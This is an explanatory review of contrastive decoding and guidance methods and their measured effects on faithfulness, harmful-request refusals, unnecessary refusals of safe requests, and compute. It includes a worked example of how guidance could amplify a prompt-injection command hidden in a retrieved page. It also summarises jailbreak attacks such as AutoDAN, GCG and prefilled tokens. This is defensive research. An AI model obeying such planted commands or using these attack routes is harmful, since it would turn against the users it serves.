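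One example shows why a prompt alone can fail. Llama-2-7B-Chat was given a passage stating that the official language of France is English, and was asked for the official language of a Frenchman's country. The positive prompt and passage raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6. "French" still led by about 0.5, so greedy decoding chose it. If the negative prompt restored the original logits, subtracting them with a β of only 0.1 would put "English" first.

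Bi and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The table gives the average percentage of answers that matched the passage, calculated from their scores for each model. The opinion prompt is an older technique that doesn't use subtraction. It presents the passage as someone's opinion and asks about that opinion.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | Opinion prompt | PromptCD |
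|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, altered passages | 51.7% | 75.1% | 81.3% |
| ConFiQA | 58.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| CoConflictQA | 68.4% | 72.0% | 75.7% |

The paper reports average improvements of 63%, 59% and 11% on the three tests. These are relative to the ordinary prompt, so they include the benefits of both a better prompt and subtraction. The opinion prompt alone achieves between half and 95% of the gain.

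Bi and colleagues also tried a second prompt without subtraction. PromptCD beat the better of the two prompts in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the median margin was only 1.8 points, and the largest was 12.8 points, for Mistral on Natural Questions. The results do not include PromptCD's own positive prompt without subtraction, so they do not isolate the effect of the contrast.

PromptCD had a clearer effect on answers from memory. On Natural Questions, the average share of responses containing the memorized answer fell from 42.2% with the ordinary prompt to 18.8% with the opinion prompt and 7.8% with PromptCD. This makes sense because the negative prompt makes memorized answers likely, so the penalty falls on them. The paper also applies the method to safety, with a different pair of prompts.

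### When the amplified instruction is a bad one

The formula applies equally to good and bad instructions. PromptCD's tests reward a model for repeating false statements that appear in the passage. Some system prompts in the GPT4All study requested "inappropriate" and "irritating" responses, and under the question given to the judges, following them counted as a success. Kim and colleagues warn that people could use stronger instruction following to spread misleading narratives, but did not measure this risk.

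In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in text that the model processes, such as a web page. How much guidance amplifies the command depends on which contexts include the page. If the page is in both contexts, the command affects both predictions, so guidance should not amplify it much. If the page is only in the positive context, guidance amplifies the command along with everything else in the page. This could happen when a developer puts retrieved pages in the system prompt and uses an empty negative prompt.

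Suppose the correct next word has a probability of 60% with or without the page, and the attacker's word has 10% with the page and 0.5% without it (illustrative figures). At β = 1, the formula gives the attacker's word a weight of 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 and the correct word a weight of 0.60. The attack succeeds at this step, although it would fail under ordinary greedy decoding. A mask with α = 0.1 does not prevent this, because the attacker's 10% exceeds the mask's 6% threshold. At β = 0.5, the attacker's word has a weight of 0.45 and ranks below the correct word.

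Researchers have measured only part of this risk. The System-Rules and TensorTrust tests put hostile instructions in the user's message, which Mu and colleagues kept in both contexts. On these tests, guidance did not make the original model more vulnerable overall, and on TensorTrust it helped. Mu and colleagues also tested training, but not guidance, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides commands in the results of an assistant's tools. Training cut the attackers' success rate from 4.2% to zero on the easiest tasks. Sanchez and colleagues say they did not test guidance against prompt injection or attempts to override a model's safety training, and they call for benchmarks that would. None of these studies measures how often a guided model obeys a command hidden in text that only the positive context contains.

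## Effects on harmlessness and on unnecessary refusals

Subtraction made several lightly trained chat models from 2023 much more likely to refuse harmful requests. Models with stronger safety training gained less. In the most independent test so far, from April 2026, subtracting a harmful prompt made Llama 3.1 refuse fewer harmful requests than a safety prompt alone did. Most of the experiments did not test whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

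### Subtracting a model trained on toxic text

DExperts, which subtracts the predictions of a model trained on toxic comments, was an early attempt to keep raw text predictors from writing insults and slurs. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested it on four older models and compared it with their own method, which uses subtraction to clean training text instead of a model's output.

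One detoxification method fine-tunes a 0.5B model on a collection of hate speech so that it predicts toxic wording well. A 3B model from the same family then rewrites each text in the collection, with instructions to remove the toxicity and keep the meaning. At each step, the software lowers the logits of tokens that the toxic model predicts more strongly than the larger model does. The more the two models' predictions differ, the more tokens it penalizes and the larger each penalty is. It leaves all other logits unchanged because ordinary contrastive decoding often changed the meaning of the text. The software produces rewrites at several temperatures and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

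Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the four older models on the cleaned text, then had them continue prompts from ToxiGen, a set of toxic statements about social groups. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, for the kinds of hate speech that the cleaned text covered.

| Model | Untreated | DExperts | Trained on cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% | 48% | 18% |
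| Llama-2-7B | 59% | 45% | 16% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 60% | 16% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 29% | 13% |

(The abstract gives GPT-2 XL's starting value as 42%, but that is the result of the best earlier methods.) Most of GPT-2 XL's improvement comes from the subtraction, which lowered its figure to 26%, from 48% with the rewriting instruction alone. When a 7B model did the rewriting, however, subtraction had almost no effect.

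Both methods made Llama-2-7B's output worse. Its perplexity rose from 7.5 to 10.6 with DExperts and to 18.4 after training on the cleaned text. That training also halved the variety of three-token sequences, which may account for part of the fall in toxicity, since 25 similar continuations are less likely to include a toxic one than 25 varied ones.

### Reversing the safety prompt

A chat model can also do harm in polite language, for example by giving usable instructions for a crime. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) address this in *ROSE Doesn't Do That* with a negative prompt instead of a toxic model. Their positive prompt is the default system prompt of Meta's Llama 2, an instruction to give helpful, honest and safe answers. The negative prompt describes a dishonest assistant that has to answer every question regardless of law or morality.

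ROSE subtracts 0.5 times the negative logits from the positive ones when the model writes an answer, and 0.7 times when it picks a multiple-choice option. Under greedy decoding, these weights are equivalent to β = 1 and β = 2.3. Both are strong penalties, and ROSE has no plausibility mask to limit them.

The table shows results for two versions of Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions but not aligned with human feedback. The first three rows give the share of harmful requests that ChatGPT judged the model to have handled safely. CValues is a multiple-choice test in Chinese about responsible behaviour.

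| Test | Alpaca-7B | With ROSE | Alpaca-13B | With ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA (200 questions) | 69.0% | 76.5% | 71.5% | 85.0% |
| HarmfulQA (1,960 questions) | 66.7% | 75.5% | 60.3% | 74.3% |
| XSTest (200 unsafe requests) | 76.5% | 88.0% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| CValues (1,712 questions) | 68.8% | 72.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% |

The ordinary runs used the same safety prompt, so these gains come from the subtraction. The prompt had a much larger effect, at least on the smaller model. Without a system prompt, Alpaca-7B answered 25% of DangerousQA safely. Adding the prompt raised this to 69%, and the subtraction added another 7.5 points.

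Gains varied among models already trained with human feedback. On CValues, Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 75.8% to 79.6%, but InternLM-chat-7B gained only 0.6 points and Qwen-chat-7B less than 0.1. ROSE did not harm performance on ordinary tasks in these tests. MMLU scores for Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions with those of a reference model, Alpaca-7B's win rate rose from 37.3% to 43.2% and Vicuna-7B's from 48.2% to 52.8%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the reversed prompt also makes bad answers to ordinary questions more likely, so penalizing those answers improves the output.

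Subtracting a reversed prompt helped more when that prompt did more harm on its own, as with Kim and colleagues' altered instructions. The method should therefore help little with a model that refuses harmful requests even under the reversed prompt. However, the negative prompt may not need to be harmful. A nonsense prompt about a juggler raised Alpaca-7B's CValues score to 71.7%, most of the way to ROSE's 72.5%.

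### Learning both prompts

In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen the contrast by training both prompts. Their method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD), converts a written safety prompt and its opposite into vectors, then adjusts those vectors without changing the model.

The training data consists of 200 requests written by ChatGPT, half of them safe and half unsafe, with three responses to each. Training makes refusals of the unsafe requests more likely under the safe prompt and less likely under the adversarial one. It also trains for normal answers to the safe requests under both prompts. If that succeeds, the model's predictions for a harmless request are nearly the same under both prompts, and the subtraction changes little. Training the prompts takes a few minutes of GPU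 time for each model.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average share of harmless responses, with a safe positive prompt used in all four columns. The two "uncensored" models had no safety examples in their instruction training.

| Model | No subtraction | Subtracting no prompt | Subtracting a written opposite | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
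| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | 72.0% | 91.2% | 85.6% | 98.6% |
| Bloom-7B | 41.6% | 60.2% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Average | 71.4% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 92.4% |

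Subtracting the prediction made with no system prompt gives two-thirds of the average gain without any training. The largest gains are on the least safe models. Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained on human feedback, scored 98% to 100% with ordinary decoding, so ACD could hardly improve their scores.

The method also needs a positive prompt that makes refusals likely. When Zhang and colleagues used no system prompt in the positive context and subtracted the learned adversarial prediction, only 15% to 19% of the uncensored Llama 2 model's responses were harmless. The subtraction had no refusal to strengthen because neither context made one likely.

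The test of ordinary performance used 100 AlpacaEval instructions and 100 TruthfulQA questions on three of the models. On AlpacaEval, the two uncensored models did as well as before against an older OpenAI model. Guanaco-7B's win rate fell from 92% to 85%, which could be chance with so few instructions. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers fell by 2 points for Guanaco-7B and did not change for the other two.

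### Penalizing the untuned base model

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead subtract the prediction of the base model from which the chat model was trained. They build on earlier evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. If an attacker can supply those tokens, the model continues from a point where its predictions are close to the base model's.

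At each step, their method lowers the logit of every token that the base model favours more than the chat model does, in proportion to the difference. For these tokens, the rule is the general formula with the chat model as the positive prediction and the base model as the negative one. Unlike the general formula, it gives no bonus to tokens that the chat model favours more.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, attacks that supplied the first four tokens succeeded 47.5% of the time with ordinary decoding and 0.2% with the penalty. The table shows the scores on other tests.

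| Test | Ordinary decoding | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier half | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| ARC, harder half | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| BoolQ | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| HellaSwag | 59.1 | 58.8 |
| WinoGrande | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| TriviaQA | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.6 | 46.3 |
| ToxiGen | 53.3 | 48.6 |

Apart from the drop on ToxiGen, no score changes by more than 1.2 points. (The two ARC rows may be swapped in the paper, since the easier half has the lower score.) But in most of these tests the model only chooses among given answers, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it writes under the penalty.

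There is reason to check whether the penalty garbles the model's writing. Bach and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far the chat model's predictions were from the base model's. In responses to harmful requests, this distance fell from about 1.8 at the start to 0.5 later on without the penalty, and from 10 to 6 with it, so the penalty changes the predictions drastically. The tokens that the base model favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting marks and common words. Suppressing these could garble a long response, which would then normally count as a failed attack.

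To avoid running a second model for every token, Bach and colleagues went on to build a similar penalty into training.

### A test by outside researchers

Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ROSE and DoLa alongside other methods that need no training in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. Theirs is the most independent check of subtraction as a safety measure, because they developed neither method and used the same benchmarks throughout.

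They also tested the default Llama 2 safety prompt by itself. ROSE uses that prompt as its positive prompt, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the subtraction. Each cell below gives the percentages for no system prompt, the safety prompt alone, and ROSE, in that order. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and AutoDAN automatically writes prompts that get past safety training.

| Model | HarmBench refusals | Successful AutoDAN attacks | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
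|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5 / 90.0 / 82.5 | 76.0 / 61.0 / 25.5 | 48.7 / 50.4 / 56.1 | 55.6 / 52.1 / 52.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5 / 100 / 99.0 | 1.0 / 1.5 / 1.0 | 31.5 / 32.3 / 34.8 | 23.7 / 22.0 / 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 / 97.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 52.5 / 21.5 | 30.7 / 36.1 / 44.8 | 45.4 / 28.4 / 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 / 97.5 / 70.0 | not tested | 41.1 / 43.3 / 53.1 | 63.8 / 55.7 / 48.8 |

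All four models refused fewer harmful requests with ROSE than with the safety prompt alone, although the difference on Llama 2 is negligible. With ROSE, both Llama 3.1 models also refused fewer than with no system prompt. These results contradict Si and colleagues' own summary, in which they report that methods of this type bring modest but consistent safety gains.

Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe responses are particularly hard to elicit from Llama 3, which would explain the result. If a model refuses even under the reversed prompt, words such as "I cannot" are likely under both prompts. Subtraction can then favour other openings, including the start of a compliant answer.

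Most of ROSE's loss in MMLU accuracy comes from the safety prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt alone lowered accuracy from 45.4% to 28.4%, and the subtraction made no further difference. Only the 70B model lost more when the subtraction was added. Scores also depend heavily on how the questions are asked, since Bach and colleagues measured 68.0% for the same 8B model with no penalty.

ROSE did better against AutoDAN, whose success rate on Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B was less than half of its rate with the safety prompt alone. Against GCG, another automated attack, the safety prompt alone was more effective on all three models tested. ROSE also raised TruthfulQA scores on every model, by 2.5 to 9.8 points over the safety prompt. This is expected, since its negative prompt tells the model to share false information. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, accuracy with ROSE was 5 to 9 points lower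 than with the safety prompt on three of the models and unchanged on the fourth.

DoLa, which subtracts an earlier layer's prediction, had little effect on safety. It changed HarmBench refusals by at most 4.5 points and left MMLU scores about the same. It was also faster than ROSE. On Llama 2 7B, responses took an average of 8.6 seconds with ordinary decoding, 10.4 with DoLa and 19.3 with ROSE.

### The cost for harmless requests

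A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a set of harmful requests. Subtraction can push a model toward refusing more because helpful answers to harmless questions share many tokens with compliant answers to harmful ones. The negative prompt makes those tokens likely, so subtraction penalizes them whether or not the question is harmful.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a program that has frozen, and take the following probabilities as illustrative. With the safety prompt, the model starts its answer with "To" 80% of the time and with "Sorry" 6% of the time. With the reversed prompt, the figures are 95% and 0.3%. At β = 1, "To" gets a weight of 0.80 × (0.80 / 0.95) = 0.67 and "Sorry" gets 0.06 × (0.06 / 0.003) = 1.2, so the model refuses a question it would have answered under ordinary greedy decoding. A plausibility mask with α = 0.1 would prevent this by excluding "Sorry",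 which falls below the 8% threshold, but neither ROSE nor ACD includes one.

The base-model penalty also applies to ordinary conversations. Bach and colleagues counted how many tokens the base model favoured at each position. At the start of a response, there were about 45 in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. Later in the response, there were about 35 in harmful contexts and 25 in harmless ones. The penalty therefore affects about two-thirds as many tokens in harmless contexts as in harmful ones.

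XSTest was designed to detect unnecessary refusals. It has 250 safe requests that a model might mistake for harmful, as well as a set of unsafe ones. Zhong and colleagues report results only for the unsafe requests, and Zhang and colleagues' main experiments include no similar test. In Si and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B refused 9% of the safe requests with no system prompt, 23% with the safety prompt and 12% with ROSE.

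On Mistral, subtraction led to fewer unnecessary refusals than the safety prompt alone, the opposite of what happens in the example. It also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 90.0% to 82.5%. Subtraction seems to have made the model less cautious overall, without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

ROSE had mixed effects on the quality of ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, where another model rates answers from 1 to 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.8 with the safety prompt to 7.2 with ROSE, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 8.9 to 8.3. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 7.8 both times. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 5.9 to 6.7, recovering most of what it had lost with the safety prompt.

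### Removing the caution that a safety prompt adds

Safety prompts can cause many unnecessary refusals. In Si and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B refused 40% of XSTest's safe requests with no system prompt and 91% with its default safety prompt.

Subtraction can reduce this caution. Comparing a model's predictions with and without a safety prompt shows which words the prompt makes more likely, and penalizing those words makes a refusal less likely. Self-CD, a 2024 method listed in Si and colleagues' survey, contrasts a safety-promoting prompt with a neutral one, and its developers tested it on unnecessary refusals. Si and colleagues did not test it themselves, so their study does not independently measure how well it works.

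The same words also begin justified refusals. Reversing the sign of a safety contrast can weaken a model's safety training. A developer who uses this remedy therefore has to test it on harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

Newer models may have less need for contrastive decoding to reduce unnecessary refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 10% of the safe requests with the safety prompt and 5% without it, while the 70B model refused 3% with the prompt and none without it. Where the prompt is the main cause of the refusals, rewriting or removing it is simpler than contrastive decoding.

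### How far to trust the scores

Nearly all of these safety scores come from automated judges. Zhong and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify responses as harmful or harmless, and checked its judgement on DangerousQA. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both rated ROSE's responses better than those from ordinary decoding on both Alpaca models, and human judges did the same on the 7B model. This supports the ranking of two methods on one small test, but it provides little evidence about whether the percentages are accurate or whether a difference of a few points is real.

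The result also depends on what the judge is asked. In direct comparisons, Zhong and colleagues asked ChatGPT which response refused more effectively. By that standard, a curt refusal can beat a reply that declines the harmful part of a request and offers safe help. When the judge only decides whether a single response is harmful, an incoherent response may pass.

Si and colleagues identified refusals with a list of phrases instead of a judge model. A response counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot", "illegal" or "harmful". A complete answer to a dangerous question can count as a refusal because it includes a legal warning, while a refusal that uses none of the phrases counts as compliance.

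Counting refusals by searching answers for a list of phrases can be misleading, as the results for SAGE show. SAGE is a prompt that tells the model to assess a request's safety before answering. With it, Mistral appeared to refuse every safe request in XSTest, but its answers on MT-Bench received an average rating of 9.1 out of 10, higher than without SAGE, so the model was clearly still answering ordinary questions. Its safety assessments probably contained phrases from the list.

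The same problem could affect the results for ROSE. ROSE penalizes stock refusal phrases that are likely under both prompts, so a model might decline in words that are not on the list. Some of the apparent fall in HarmBench refusals could be a change of wording, and only reading the responses would show how much.

Shao and colleagues report toxicity scores that have a different weakness. They used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the cleaned texts and to score the models trained on them. The models may therefore have learned to write text that Detoxify rates as harmless but a human reader might still find offensive. Scoring the output with a second classifier or with human judges would have been a better test.

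## Comparison with selecting among sampled outputs

A developer can also generate several complete answers and keep one, instead of changing how the model picks each token. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 20 answers raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy about three times as much as contrastive decoding did, but it used about 20 times the computation of a single answer. Using both gave the best result. For chat answers, subtracting a reference model's predictions beat picking the better of two samples with about the same computation, at least for models trained with DPO.

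### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-n samples n complete answers, rates each with a scorer and returns the highest-rated one. The scorer is often a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. If the answers are computer programs, the scorer can be a set of tests.

Majority vote needs no scorer. The software extracts the final answer from each sampled solution and returns the most frequent one. If 20 solutions give "18" nine times, "24" six times and five other numbers once each, the vote returns "18", even though most of the solutions give a different answer. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but not for essays, because no two would match. It also fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. If 40% of solutions reach the same wrong number and 30% reach the right one, drawing more samples only makes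 the vote more likely to return the wrong number.

Both methods judge an answer once it is complete, so they can use information that is unavailable during generation, such as whether a program runs. But neither can return an answer that the model did not generate. If the model answers correctly 1% of the time, 16 samples have about a 15% chance of including a correct answer. If it answers correctly once in a million attempts, 16 samples will almost never include one. Guidance changes the token probabilities. Doubling the probability of the right token at each of ten steps makes the right answer about 1,000 times as likely.

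### How far best-of-n can move the output

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the selected answers and ordinary samples has a simple upper limit:

**divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1) ÷ n**

An answer's rank u is the share of ordinary samples that score below it. Among ordinary samples, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among selected answers. The average of log u among them is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

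For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 3.17 for n = 64. Each doubling of n doubles the compute needed for sampling but adds at most 0.69 nats.

The derivation assumes that each answer has a negligible share of the probability. When a few answers hold most of it, the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The same happens when a model has two equally likely answers. Best-of-16 then returns the worse answer only once in 65,536 tries, but the probability of the better one only about doubles.

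The limit applies to a whole answer of any length, whereas guidance adds divergence at each token. In the four-token example used to explain the mask, contrastive decoding at β = 0.5 diverges from the expert's prediction by 0.066 nats, so 28 such tokens would reach the limit for best-of-16. At β = 1, eight would be enough. Guidance changes most tokens much less than this, but the changes add up over the hundreds of tokens in a long answer.

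### What each method needs

Guidance needs the logits from both predictions at every step. Si and colleagues (April 2026) therefore class contrastive methods as usable only with open-weight models. Selection needs only finished text, so it works through any commercial API that accepts repeated requests.

An interface that also returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens would allow a rough version of guidance. The customer's software could request one token at a time under each prompt and combine the two lists. But tokens that appeared only in the positive prompt's list would have no probability under the negative prompt to subtract, and these are often the tokens that guidance should promote most.

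Best-of-n needs a scorer that can tell good answers from bad ones, which is hard to get. Berdoz and colleagues trained reward models on a tenth of several preference datasets. The models agreed with the recorded preference between two answers 62.4% to 93.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Selection also makes users wait longer for the first word, because best-of-n can't show anything until it has compared the finished answers. A guided model can display words as it generates them.

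### Computing cost

A common estimate is that a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. By this estimate, a 1.5B amateur adds 2.3% to the computation of a 65B expert. O'Brien and Lewis also accounted for the slightly longer answers that contrastive decoding produced, and got an increase of 3.25%.

A negative prompt roughly doubles the computation. In Si and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, ROSE more than doubled the time per response, partly because its responses averaged 356 tokens instead of 324. It took 2.04 times as long per token. Peak memory rose by only about 1 GB, or 4%.

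DoLa appeared to take much less time than ROSE in those tests, but its responses were also much shorter, at about 235 tokens. It took about 65% longer per token than ordinary decoding.

Sampling n answers multiplies the computation for generating text by n, and best-of-n also runs the scorer on each answer. The answers are independent, so suitable hardware can generate them at the same time. The two predictions in guidance can also run in parallel. Alignment-Aware Decoding, which subtracts the reference model from a DPO-trained one, generated text at about half the speed of greedy decoding on one GPU and about three-quarters on two.

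A developer can avoid repeating this extra computation for every answer by training the model on the improved output. Berdoz and colleagues generated new preference pairs, using their method for the chosen responses and nucleus sampling for the rejected ones, and trained the model on them with DPO. On two datasets, the retrained model's greedy answers beat the original's 62% and 63% of the time. The answers were worse after a second round than after the first.

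### Whether guidance equals a model twice the size

Guidance doubles the computation, so a developer could instead run a model twice as large for the same computation. Sanchez and colleagues claim that the two options generally perform equally well. For each of nine benchmarks, they fitted one curve of accuracy against computation for guided models and another for unguided ones, then tested whether the curves differed. At a significance threshold of 0.01, they found no difference on five benchmarks, while guidance did better on two and the larger model did better on the other two.

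Failing to find a difference does not show that the curves are equal, especially with only 15 models on each. The result also depends on the significance threshold, since only three benchmarks would show no difference at the more usual 0.05. The guided curves also used the best guidance strength for each model, which favours guidance.

The table makes the comparison more directly, using the scores Sanchez and colleagues published for β = 0.5. Each pair consists of a model with guidance and a model about twice its size without guidance. The last column gives the p-value from their test of the curves.

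| Benchmark | Pythia 1.4B / 2.8B | LLaMA 7B / 13B | LLaMA 30B / 65B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 72.7 / 64.6 | 81.3 / 76.2 | 83.9 / 79.1 | 0.000 |
| SciQ | 85.1 / 83.3 | 75.4 / 91.1 | 96.4 / 95.1 | 0.008 |
| ARC, easier half | 59.6 / 58.8 | 58.9 / 74.8 | 83.2 / 79.7 | 0.355 |
| ARC, harder half | 29.6 / 33.1 | 43.9 / 47.8 | 57.4 / 55.6 | 0.216 |
| HellaSwag | 54.3 / 59.3 | 76.9 / 79.1 | 85.3 / 84.1 | 0.012 |
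| PIQA | 72.5 / 73.6 | 79.8 / 80.1 | 82.3 / 82.3 | 0.030 |
| BoolQ | 63.8 / 64.7 | 71.8 / 78.0 | 80.0 / 84.8 | 0.345 |
| TriviaQA | 15.9 / 22.1 | 52.7 / 62.4 | 67.9 / 73.3 | 0.008 |
| WinoGrande | 56.0 / 60.1 | 65.5 / 72.8 | 74.1 / 77.4 | 0.003 |

The guided smaller model wins 9 of the 27 comparisons, ties one and loses 17. BoolQ shows the weakness of the argument, because the larger model wins in all three pairs although the test found no significant difference. (LLaMA-7B's unguided scores on SciQ and the easier ARC questions are lower than Pythia 1.4B's, so its large losses there may reflect a fault in the evaluation.)

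These results support the narrower claim that guidance helps more than doubling the model's size on LAMBADA, where the answer depends heavily on the prompt, but less than doubling does on TriviaQA and WinoGrande. A guided small model can still be the practical choice when the larger one doesn't fit in memory.

### Majority vote on reasoning problems

O'Brien and Lewis combined contrastive decoding with majority voting by sampling 20 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives LLaMA-65B's accuracy. The first two columns of scores are for a single greedy answer.

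| Benchmark | One answer | One contrastive answer | Vote of 20 | Vote of 20 contrastive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.0% | 56.8% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| ASDiv | 67.2% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| SVAMP | 69.1% | 67.8% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| AQuA | 33.3% | 36.9% | 38.2% | 39.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| StrategyQA | 69.5% | 71.5% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

On GSM8K, voting adds 17.0 points, contrastive decoding adds 5.8, and the two together add 23.0, almost exactly the sum. Voting is the stronger method if computation is plentiful, but contrastive decoding gains more per unit of computation, since it requires only 3.25% more computation. O'Brien and Lewis emphasize this efficiency.

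Subtraction raised the accuracy of single sampled solutions by 6.5 points and the accuracy after voting by 6.0 points, so the gains from the two methods add almost perfectly. If subtraction had only prevented occasional random slips, its gain should have shrunk much more after voting, because voting would have corrected most of those slips anyway. Subtraction therefore seems to make the correct answer more common on problems where the model would otherwise tend towards a wrong one.

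The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Voting did not help on CommonsenseQA, and contrastive decoding added nothing to the vote on StrategyQA.

On this benchmark, a negative prompt is harder to justify than a small amateur model. It takes as much computation as generating a second sample, and it raised LLaMA-65B's greedy score by only one point. With twice the computation of one answer, a developer could use either guidance or best-of-2. Voting needs at least three samples to be useful, because two that disagree leave a tie.

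### Less variety among repeated attempts

Selection works best when the samples differ, and guidance can make them more alike. Sanchez and colleagues measured this on HumanEval with pass@k, the share of programming problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. Best-of-k with a perfect scorer would solve the same share. The table shows their results for the 350M CodeGen model.

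| Temperature | pass@1, no guidance | pass@1, β = 0.25 | pass@100, no guidance | pass@100, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 11.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 0.6 | 8.9% | 9.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.8 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 29.4% | 24.9% |

At a temperature of 0.2, guidance slightly raises the success rate of a single attempt but lowers the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts by 3.1 percentage points, or about 5 of the 164 problems. Sanchez and colleagues found many problems that the model occasionally solved without guidance but never with it.

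When guidance makes hard problems less likely to be solved, it can reduce pass@1 slightly but pass@100 a lot. Suppose it cuts the chance of solving a hard problem from 2% to 0.1% per attempt. The chance of success on a single attempt falls by 1.9 percentage points, while the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls from 87% to 10%.

The loss is less consistent than Sanchez and colleagues suggest, since it disappears at a temperature of 0.6 in the table. Their results for the larger CodeGen models could show whether the loss is consistent, but the appendix has the same problem as the main text, giving identical figures for the 2B and 6B models at all three temperatures. Whichever model those figures describe, guidance lowered its pass@100 from 29.8% to 28.0% at β = 0.25 and a temperature of 0.2, but raised it from 36.5% to 38.3% at 0.6 and from 33.5% to 37.6% at 0.8. At β =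 1, pass@100 was lower than without guidance at all three temperatures.

For the 350M model, the best settings depend on the number of attempts. The highest pass@1 was 11.8%, with weak guidance (β = 0.1) at a temperature of 0.2. The highest pass@100 was 29.4%, with no guidance at a temperature of 0.8.

Majority vote benefits when the right answer becomes more common, even if rare answers disappear, which is why contrastive decoding could improve its accuracy on GSM8K. Best-of-n with a reliable scorer can select a correct answer that appears only once, so it loses more when guidance removes rare answers.

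### Best-of-n at equal computation

Alignment-Aware Decoding runs two models of the same size for each token, so it takes about as much compute as sampling two answers. Berdoz and colleagues compared it with best-of-2 on six preference datasets. They trained the DPO model and the scorer that picked between the two samples on the same tenth of the data. A separate oracle reward model, trained on more data, rated the final answers.

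The table gives the average oracle ratings for an 8B Llama model. Ratings are comparable only within a row, because each dataset has its own scale. The last column shows how often the oracle rated Alignment-Aware Decoding's answer above the one from best-of-2.

| Dataset | Greedy | Best-of-2 | EFT | Alignment-Aware Decoding | Wins against best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 2.22 | 85% |
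| Argilla | 2.55 | 3.16 | 4.65 | 5.90 | 86% |
| OpenRLHF mixture | 4.93 | 5.60 | 6.84 | 7.60 | 85% |
| HH-RLHF | −1.08 | −0.91 | −0.98 | −0.34 | 61% |
| Skywork | 13.64 | 14.15 | 15.57 | 19.27 | 76% |
| Nectar | 2.12 | 2.64 | 3.30 | 3.70 | 93% |

Emulated fine-tuning (EFT) adds a multiple of the same log-ratio to the reference model's log-probabilities. Berdoz and colleagues set EFT's strength to 4. If that strength is the multiple, their version is the general formula with β = 3 and no mask.

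Alignment-Aware Decoding beat best-of-2 on all six datasets for each of four models, which ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. HH-RLHF is the most relevant dataset for safety because it records human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The advantage there was the smallest for the 8B model. The single rating combines the two qualities, so it is unclear whether the answers became more helpful, less harmful or both.

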